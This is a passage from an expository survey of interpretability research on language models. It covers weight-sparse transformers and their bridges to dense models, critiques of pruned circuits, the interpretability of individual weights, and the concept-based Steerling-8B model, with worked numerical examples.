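Dense networks may also need less modification to be interpretable than designers of sparse networks assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that pruned neurons often matched a model's predictions better than transcoders did. Small circuits of neurons are therefore not unique to sparse networks. The Sparse Transformer's advantage is that its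 neurons are much easier to describe, at least in a five-layer model of children's stories. Its creators say that a model of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or general knowledge.

Researchers could use the published grid of models to partly test whether the ranking of tools holds as more neurons become active. They could repeat the recovery experiment at the same width with 8, 16, 32 and 64 active neurons. If the transcoder's lead shrank steadily, there would be little reason to expect it in a dense network. A stable lead would make a lead in dense networks more plausible, though even 64 active neurons out of 8,192 is less than 1%.

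## Weight-sparse transformers and their bridges to ordinary models

Sparse activations limit how many neurons respond to a token, but each neuron can still read from and write to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limit the connections instead. They trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs. They also trained translators, called bridges, between a sparse network and an existing ordinary one. Bridges are a direct attempt at internal match, since they are meant to make the sparse network follow the same steps as the ordinary one.

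### Training with almost all the weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2, mostly with 8 layers and 2,048 entries per activation, and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers keep only the largest entries of each weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −1.3 and could keep two entries, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.3. The share kept starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zero weight can come back, because training still calculates an update for every weight, and a large enough update puts it among the largest.

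The rule also covers the token embeddings. The researchers also keep only a quarter of the activations at points inside each layer, a much milder limit than in the TopK language models. They leave one component dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to encode which token usually follows which, and the table is easy to interpret even though it is dense.

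Gao explains why researchers sparsify weights in a separate post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. When most weights are zero, researchers can be sure that units interact sparsely and that no interference weights (small unwanted connections like those superposition creates) link them.

### Pruning a model down to a circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether earlier code made the variable a set or a string.

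They then look for the smallest part of the model that can do each task. Each node is a single neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The simplest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one entry and writes one entry, has three nodes and two edges.

Every node gets a switch. A learned number $\tau_i$ turns node $i$ on if it is positive and off if it is negative, and a node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training text. This is mean ablation. With the model's own weights fixed, the search adjusts the switches to minimise

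$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\cdot(\text{number of nodes switched on}),$$

where $c$ sets the pressure towards small circuits. A switch that jumps from off to on has no slope for training to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve as a substitute. The standard target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference comes from counting edges. If a circuit in a dense model contains 20 neurons and 20 entries that they read, it has 400 edges between them, because none of the weights is zero. A circuit with the same number of nodes in a sparse model might have 30. But Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes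 instead and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. Drori tested small models trained on children's stories on three language tasks. On one task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller than on the other two tasks.

The pruned circuit is sufficient for the task by construction, since it reaches the target loss with everything else held at its average. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues instead held the circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task fell severely.

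They chose mean ablation over activation patching, the method that Draye and colleagues used for sparse attention. Good scores were easier to get with patching, but it can miss steps that both prompts in a pair share. In the set-or-string task, both prompts use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that carries the name forward.

Sparser models have smaller circuits but predict worse. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves this trade-off. In the experiments, wider models had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Doubling the width halves the average number of connections per neuron and allows more choices of where to place them. More training text also lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

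### The string-closing circuit

Small circuits aren't necessarily understandable, so the researchers worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. The clearest circuit closes strings, using 12 nodes and 9 edges to do nearly the whole task in two steps.

1. At the token that opens the string, two neurons in the first MLP read the token's embedding. One is positive for either kind of quote mark and acts as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
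2. At the final token, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. It therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query-key match is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening quote then gets $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or 95%, of the attention. If the type neuron is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the final token receives +0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

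The head's query is almost constant, which further simplifies the explanation. Fixing it across all the training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. Because of the other 32 connections, the description covers only part of what these units do. The researchers also found that some of the circuits' nodes have a single meaning across all the training text, while others do not.

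### The bracket-counting circuit and its errors

In another task, the model must decide whether to end a list with "]" or, if the list is nested inside another, with "]]". It uses an average to work out how deeply the brackets are nested.

The embedding of an open bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream. An attention head adds these into a single value that detects open brackets. This head attends almost equally to every token, so it outputs the average of that value over the text so far, which the model uses as its measure of nesting depth. A later head turns the depth into a yes-or-no signal. Its softmax includes an attention sink, a fixed extra term that absorbs most of the attention unless a token matches strongly. Only a large enough depth overcomes the sink, and the head then raises the probability of "]]".

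Suppose the detector is 1 on open brackets and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit answers correctly. But an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list also raises the average to 0.2, so the circuit is likely to answer "]]" incorrectly. In a nested list of 20 tokens with two open brackets, the average drops to 0.1, so the circuit is likely to answer "]" incorrectly.

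Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them. The long-list error occurred in the unpruned model and closely followed the strength of the depth signal. These tests are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the search for the circuit never used such inputs.

The long-list error also appeared in dense models of similar capability, which suggests that they may average over brackets too. The evidence is weaker than in the sparse model because attention always divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so other ways of tracking depth could also get worse as the list grows. A closer test would look for a depth signal in the dense model and check whether it shrinks as the errors appear.

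The bracket circuit is also less tidy than the one for strings. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. Their account covers six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and omits 59 other units, which have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

### Circuits that misdescribe the sparse model

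A sparse model's circuits can help explain a dense model only if they accurately describe the sparse model itself. Drori found that pruning can produce circuits that don't. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The circuit therefore performed a behaviour that the full model would not be expected to show.

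A circuit for a real task can also be wrong. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by predicting the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned one model on such prompts 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed when both names had the same gender, because they relied on the second name. The full model got 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it must mostly use the first name.

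Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, a head that attended strongly to the name in the full model attended equally to all tokens in the pruned one.

A reader of Drori's post explains how this can happen. A search that may freeze thousands of nodes at once can find a set whose removal has large effects that cancel out in just the way the task requires. The reader proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to maximize the loss by choosing which nodes outside the circuit to freeze. A circuit that relied on a lucky combination would fail this test.

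Drori may have made the problem worse by freezing nodes at zero. This gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues, who used averages, also concede that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from other texts. Hand checks support the string and bracket circuits, and successful predictions also support the bracket circuit. The result for all 20 tasks rests mainly on pruning, so the factor of 16 compares the sizes of circuits that can do a task, which may not be the ones the models use. Drori criticizes the pruning method and draws no conclusion against training with sparse weights.

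### What individual weights do

One way to avoid the problem is to study a weight without choosing a task or pruning anything. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description is enough to identify when a single weight matters, across the full range of text the model was trained on. They tested the sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and Pythia-70m as another dense control.

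They set each sampled MLP weight to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it at every token. They showed a language model the passages with the largest changes, and it wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions that return true or false for each token. One returns true if the token is "import" or "from".

To score a function $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true. Let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ its loss without the weight and $L_f$ its loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is true. The recovery is

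$$R(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3000 nats, removing the weight raises it to 2.3010, and restoring the weight where $f$ is true lowers it to 2.3001. The recovery is then 0.9. The researchers also restore the weight only where $f$ is false, which should recover almost nothing. If that recovers 0.1, the function's score is the smaller of 0.9 and $1 - 0.1$, which is 0.9. A description must score at least 0.75 and be true of no more than half the tokens, a limit that rules out "always". For the "import" and "from" function, the recovery was 100% where it was true and 0% elsewhere.

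The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

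The paper's summary puts the interpretable share of a sparse model's weights at 12 to 31%, but the strictest figures are 9.6 and 15.0%. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because both learned from the same stories. The sparse model's advantage between them is about twofold on one new text and sixfold on the strictest measure.

Part of the sixfold figure may come from noise. A weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect on the loss, so its score varies more from sample to sample, and the strict test rejects it even if its description is correct. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size. The absolute rates are less reliable than the models' ranking, because using a different language model to describe the weights changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points.

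The rates may also be too low, because the functions can't easily express properties such as "this word refers to a person". Such limits can lower scores a lot. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could look back eight tokens, because it's impossible to tell from the current token alone whether a quote mark opens or closes a string.

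The study adds detail that a label for a whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But even a perfect score shows only when a weight matters and not, as the researchers note, what it then computes.

### Why the researchers built bridges

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that multiply such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered, so the hardware either multiplies many zeros or uses the slower circuits. Many neurons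 also die during training, which wastes more compute.

The circuit comparison holds pretraining loss equal, but the sparse model needs far more compute to reach that loss. The group also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a problem that Barez and colleagues still list as open. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method will probably never produce a frontier model, and they would like to use sparse models to explain dense ones instead.

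### How a bridge works

The researchers train a sparse model alongside a dense model that has already been trained. Before every attention sublayer and every MLP, a bridge connects the two residual streams. Its encoder $f_i$ turns the dense activation $\mathbf{h}^d_i$ into an estimate of the sparse model's activation $\mathbf{h}^s_i$, and its decoder $g_i$ translates back. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest results, while the decoder is linear. A bridge is thus a kind of SAE for the dense model, except that its latents are the entries of the sparse model's residual stream, which the sparse model uses to compute its predictions.

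The sparse model still learns to predict text, and three further terms tie it to the dense one. The first penalises errors of translation in both directions:

$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(\mathbf{h}^d_i),\,\mathbf{h}^s_i\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(\mathbf{h}^s_i),\,\mathbf{h}^d_i\big)\Big].$$

NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the target's size. The other two terms use runs that begin in one model and finish in the other:

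$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbf{y}^d,\,S_i(f_i(\mathbf{h}^d_i))\big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbf{y}^d,\,D_i(g_i(\mathbf{h}^s_i))\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}^d$ is the dense model's own prediction, and $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the sparse and dense models from sublayer $i$ onwards. For example, a run might use the dense model for five sublayers, encode the result and pass it through the remaining sublayers of the sparse model. If the prediction stays the same, the sparse model's later layers can use what the dense model has computed.

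This is a much stronger requirement than matching final outputs, which a network can do through different internal computations. But the loss covers only the few runs that switch models once, out of the 256 ways to choose one model or the other for each of a 4-layer model's 8 sublayers. Gao and colleagues say they would ideally train on all the combinations.

### Steering the dense model from the sparse one

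To test the bridges, the researchers changed one feature in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. They compared a channel's activation on two prompts, such as one with a double quote and one with a single quote, and used the difference at each token $t$:

$$\mathbf{x}^d_t \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{x}^d_t + \alpha\,\rho\,(a'_t - a_t)\,\mathbf{g}_c .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^d_t$ is the dense model's activation, $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the channel's values on the actual and the alternative prompt, and $\mathbf{g}_c$ is the decoder's direction for channel $c$. The factor $\rho$ corrects for the different scales of the two models, and the steering strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If the channel's value is 2 for a double quote and −3 for a single quote, steering at full strength adds $-5\,\mathbf{g}_c$, ignoring the scale correction.

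The first experiment used a 4-layer dense model and a 4-layer sparse model whose string-closing circuit resembled the one above. The researchers chose the channel that records the quote type just before the last attention sublayer. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and steered it towards a single quote. The probability of a closing single quote rose steeply.

In the other experiment, the dense model had to end "while True" with a colon and "return True" with a new line. A second sparse model, bridged to the same dense model, had a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Steering this channel on a "return True" line made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues describe it as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

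### Whether the dense model uses the same circuit

How the bridges were trained explains some of this success. The sparse model's decoded activations are trained to produce the dense model's predictions, for both single and double quotes. Because the decoder is linear, adding the whole decoded difference between a single-quote activation and a double-quote one should tend to switch the dense model's answer. But training did not require a single channel to carry enough of that difference to switch it. The quote experiment therefore shows that one readable unit of the sparse model corresponds to a direction that strongly affects the dense model's choice of quote mark.

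The colon experiment is weaker evidence because it edits the model just before the last MLP, close to the output, where a direction could favour colons without representing how the line began. Both experiments also show only that adding a direction changes the answer. Such an edit can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as in the counterexample by Makelov and others. A useful complement would be to remove the quote-type direction from the dense model and check whether the model still produces the correct quote type.

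Corresponding features can also belong to different circuits. Suppose the sparse model copies the quote type with one head, while the dense model uses five heads that each copy a fifth of it. The activations before and after the sublayer could match perfectly, the mixed runs would work, and steering would have the same effect. A researcher who relied on the sparse circuit would still misunderstand how the dense model moves the information. Researchers could test the connections by finding the dense head that supposedly matches the sparse one, blocking its attention to the opening quote, and checking whether the dense model fails in the same way. They could also compare several sparse models bridged to the same dense model. If their circuits for one task differed, at most one of them could be the dense model's own.

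Gao and colleagues present the experiments as preliminary. As further evidence that sparse and dense models are similar, they report that the correlation between the two models' losses on individual tokens is comparable to that between two dense models trained from different seeds. This result compares only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show whether their circuits are similar.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) directly compared circuits from dense and 75% weight-sparse models and found no clear sign that they were shared. Sheng and Fu trained the models to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, extracted a circuit from each, and grouped its connections by layer and type. About 16% of the groups in either circuit's top ten appeared in both top tens, almost the same as the 15.5% from weighted random selection.

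The overlap between attention heads was 3% when ties in the ranking were broken at random. It had first appeared to be 67% because many heads had tied scores and the ranking ordered them by head number. Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because separately trained models can use differently numbered heads for the same function. In one example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models followed the same general path through different components. Their models had no bridges, so the study doesn't show whether bridges would make the circuits more similar.

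### Factorising the dense model's own weights

Nobody seems to have published a direct extension of bridges by October 2026. Gao and colleagues suggested training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, which would need less compute. A different approach dispenses with the second network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense model's weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices,

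$$W \approx AB .$$

A row of new units lies between $A$ and $B$, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses the non-zero weights so that $AB$ gives nearly the same results as $W$ on a sample of the model's activations. Researchers can then prune the new units to a circuit in the usual way.

Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices with sparse factorisations in models of up to 27 billion parameters and needed fewer edges than transcoders that preserved the model's loss equally well. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, keeping about a third as many non-zero weights. Accumulated errors raised the loss to 3.90 nats, and fine-tuning the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times more text. On two of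 four tasks, the two models' circuits needed similar numbers of edges. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch did almost no harm, while the factorised model's circuits were necessary.

When only one matrix changes and the approximation is close, there is more reason to think this method describes the original model than to think a bridge does, because each pair of sparse matrices replaces a known part of that model. There is less reason to think so for the fully replaced GPT-2, because its fine-tuning optimized only text prediction and did not require the repaired layers to keep their original computations. The comparison with sparse training was also done at 68% zeros, far below the 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so it provides little evidence about the setting in which they found circuits of a dozen nodes.

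## A language model built around named concepts: Steerling-8B

Weight-sparse training can produce circuits of a dozen nodes, but researchers still have to work out what each node means. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, instead chose the concepts before training. They compiled a list of more than 33,000 named concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to make its predictions from those concepts as far as possible. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest interpretable-by-design language model publicly available in August 2026. Steerling-8B has no earlier version that the concepts should match, so the relevant questions are how well they describe this network and how much the design reduces its performance.

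### Concept bottleneck models

The design goes back to Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who split a classifier into two parts. One part, $g$, maps an input $\mathbf{x}$ to a short list of concepts that people have chosen in advance. The other, $f$, predicts the answer from that list alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = g(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{\mathbf{c}}).$$

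For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. If the model wrongly detects bone spurs, a doctor can correct that entry and recompute the answer with $f$. Image classifiers based on named attributes had existed for about a decade, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), but people had to label every training image by hand. Models trained on images with captions later removed that requirement.

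Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions. In joint training, both learn together, with a weight that balances accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the answer. All three methods produced models that made about as many errors as ordinary models.

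A short list of concepts is enough for grading arthritis but not for writing text, because no list of topics contains everything needed to predict the next word. In 2024, Ismail and others adapted the design to models that generate data by adding an "unknown" channel for information the named concepts miss. Steerling-8B, which Ismail also worked on, uses the same idea.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

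No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so Madsen and colleagues built one, called Atlas. A language model read 44 million passages, mostly a few sentences long, and wrote about 500 million short tags. The researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 clusters that made little sense. A language model named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates. Atlas has 33,732 concepts, including about 126 labels added separately, mostly for tone and references to demographic groups. The concepts range from broad topics to narrow ones such as dropout in recurrent networks. About 38% fall under science and 8% under medicine.

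The group then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to all 11 billion chunks of the training text. A language model rated the assigned labels 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Steerling-8B therefore learned its concepts from fairly noisy labels.

People also checked the concept names. Nine annotators saw lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a given concept, covering 100 concepts, and tried to name what the words in each list had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent list in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar concepts. These results support the names as descriptions of the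 text, but the study doesn't test whether the variables inside Steerling-8B carry those meanings.

Fixing the list in advance is also meant to give explanations from different training runs at least a shared vocabulary, because two models with equal accuracy can give contradictory explanations. Two runs could still attach somewhat different meanings to the same name.

### The module between transformer and output

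Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Otherwise it has an ordinary 32-layer transformer, whose final activation $\mathbf{h}$ would normally go straight to the output layer. The concept module first splits this activation into three parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = \underbrace{\sum_{i} k_i \mathbf{K}_i}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} u_j \mathbf{U}_j}_{\text{unknown}} + \underbrace{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_{\text{residual}} .$$

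Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{K}_i$ is a direction the model learns for it. The unknown part has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels in advance. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active on a token. The residual is whatever the known and unknown parts leave out.

The output layer is linear. It gives each possible token $y$ a score, called a logit, by multiplying $\mathbf{h}$ by a list of weights $\mathbf{W}_y$. The logit is therefore a sum as well:

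$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,\mathbf{K}_i\cdot\mathbf{W}_y + \sum_j u_j\,\mathbf{U}_j\cdot\mathbf{W}_y + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathbf{W}_y .$$

Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to $\mathbf{h}$, however poor the concepts are. One could split an ordinary model's final activation in the same way with an SAE and its reconstruction error. Any advantage of Steerling-8B must come from training, which shapes the transformer and the concepts together. The training loss is

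$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ measures how well the model fills in masked tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$ compares the named concepts with the Atlas labels. Those labels apply to whole chunks, so the model first combines a concept's strengths $k_{c,t}$ at the masked tokens into the probability that it occurs at least once:

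$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}) .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ trains the unknown part to reproduce what the labelled concepts don't capture, which shrinks the residual. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$ penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Training also switches off the residual at random so the model can't depend on it too heavily.

### Five conditions for faithfulness

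Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces explanations that meet five conditions.

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If the predicted change in a logit is $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ and the actual change is $\Delta\ell_y$, then $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$.
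3. Validity: the intervention puts the model in a kind of state that it met in training.
4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up what the paper calls causal faithfulness, a strict form of description fit. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which includes label accuracy. An explanation can have either kind without the other.

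Suppose the logit for "pasta" is 5.0, of which a cookery concept contributes 2.4, a concept for Italy 1.1 and the residual 1.5. According to this explanation, removing the cookery concept should lower the logit to 2.6. Setting that concept's strength to zero in the module gives exactly 2.6, because the output layer only adds the contributions. The predicted and actual logits agree, so the tolerance $\xi$ can be zero.

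The decomposition is exact only for the last step. The 32 layers that compute how strongly each concept applies are as opaque as those in any other transformer. If someone instead deletes the word "recipe" from the prompt, the transformer recomputes everything. The cookery concept might disappear and the Italy concept might fall from 1.1 to 0.7, leaving a logit of 2.2, and the decomposition can't predict these changes. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim a guarantee for specified questions, not an understanding of every neuron and attention head.

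A concept can also contribute a lot to a logit without affecting the choice of token. Suppose "rice" has a logit of 4.0, and the cookery concept contributes 2.4 to it, the same as it contributes to "pasta". Removing the concept lowers the logits for "pasta" and "rice" to 2.6 and 1.6. They are still 1.0 apart, so "pasta" remains 2.7 times as likely as "rice". Explaining why "pasta" is more likely therefore requires comparing each concept's contributions to the two logits.

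Validity mattered in practice when the researchers tried to steer the model. They added a concept's direction to the activations in the transformer's later layers, which they had not done during pretraining. This worked badly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers then added short training phases with injected concepts. In a comparison of two otherwise identical runs, these phases raised a combined score for concept expression and fluency from 1.088 to 1.189 out of 2 and hardly changed benchmark scores. The full model scored 1.148 after this second stage of training. Describing the concept in the prompt had already given 1.156 in the pretrained model, so steering offers no clear advantage over prompting on this test.

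### What the scaling experiments measured

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the module makes models worse as they grow by training ordinary next-token models and diffusion models of different sizes, with and without it. For each amount of compute $C$, they found the model size with the lowest loss, and they fitted the curve $\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$ to those losses. A more negative exponent means the loss falls faster as compute increases. The last column, which comes from a separate fit, shows the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute and data, with 90% intervals.

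| Model family | Exponent | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Estimated minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The paper describes the performance lost to interpretability as "a small, fixed scaling offset". This offset is the change in the fitted exponents (−0.010 for next-token models and −0.019 for diffusion models) rather than a constant gap in loss, and the paper gives no such gap in nats. If the fitted curves held indefinitely, models with concepts would eventually overtake models without them.

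Madsen and colleagues give a more plausible reason for the steeper curves. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. This puts the small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. The results therefore show no sign of a growing penalty, but the size of the penalty at 8 billion parameters is unknown. Measuring it would require training an ordinary diffusion model of that size on the same text.

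The range is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude of compute" in the paper's summary. The target budgets for the models with concepts run from $10^{19}$ to $3.09\times10^{20}$ operations, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these. Its loss was 2.72 nats, close to the 2.61 that the researchers predicted from the small models, which supports the fitted curve only for models with the module.

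### How much of the prediction passes through named concepts

All four measures of interpretability improved with compute across the small models, although compute alone explained only 50 to 75% of the variation. The table compares the values predicted from those models with the actual values for Steerling-8B at three stages. Mid-training used a further 150 billion tokens, with better data, and included the steering phases.

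| Measure | Predicted | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The reported concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the module detects the right concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In a test of the labelling model, each chunk received about eight labels. If that is typical, a model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0022. Precision and recall for individual concepts would be more informative.

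The independence loss measures how strongly the known and unknown parts vary together. It rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, fell during mid-training and then reached its highest value after instruction tuning, so more training did not steadily separate the two parts.

Alignment is the best evidence on whether the labels are accurate. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its direction favours most. The average rating was close to 4, the rating for a concept when most of its tokens fit. The rating covers only a concept's effect on the output, so it doesn't show what activates the concept.

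Concept contribution is the paper's measure of coverage:

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|} ,$$

where each term is that part's contribution to the logit. On average, 87.6% passed through the concept module in the mid-trained model. But this figure combines named concepts with the 101,196 unnamed ones, and the paper gives no figure for the named ones alone. If the Italy concept in the pasta example were an unknown one, the measure would be 3.5 out of 5.0, or 70%, while named concepts contributed 48%. In a one-billion-parameter model, replacing a compressed version of the unknown part with a full one raised the measure from about 0.80 to 0.90, so the unnamed concepts clearly affect it.

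The measure also ignores signs. If the known part contributes +4.0, the unknown part −3.5 and the residual +0.5, the logit is 1.0. The residual equals half of that, but the formula still gives the known and unknown parts a combined share of 94%.

Removing the residual would automatically raise the measure to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a model with one billion parameters, and its accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31%, with a lasting rise in the loss. They kept the residual, so Steerling-8B owes part of its performance to a channel that the concepts don't explain, and it would have performed worse without it.

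### Benchmarks and an outside test

The mid-trained Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times more compute, average 57.8%. Steerling-8B's average is about 11% lower in relative terms, in line with the paper's claim of "approximately 10%". It scores higher than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

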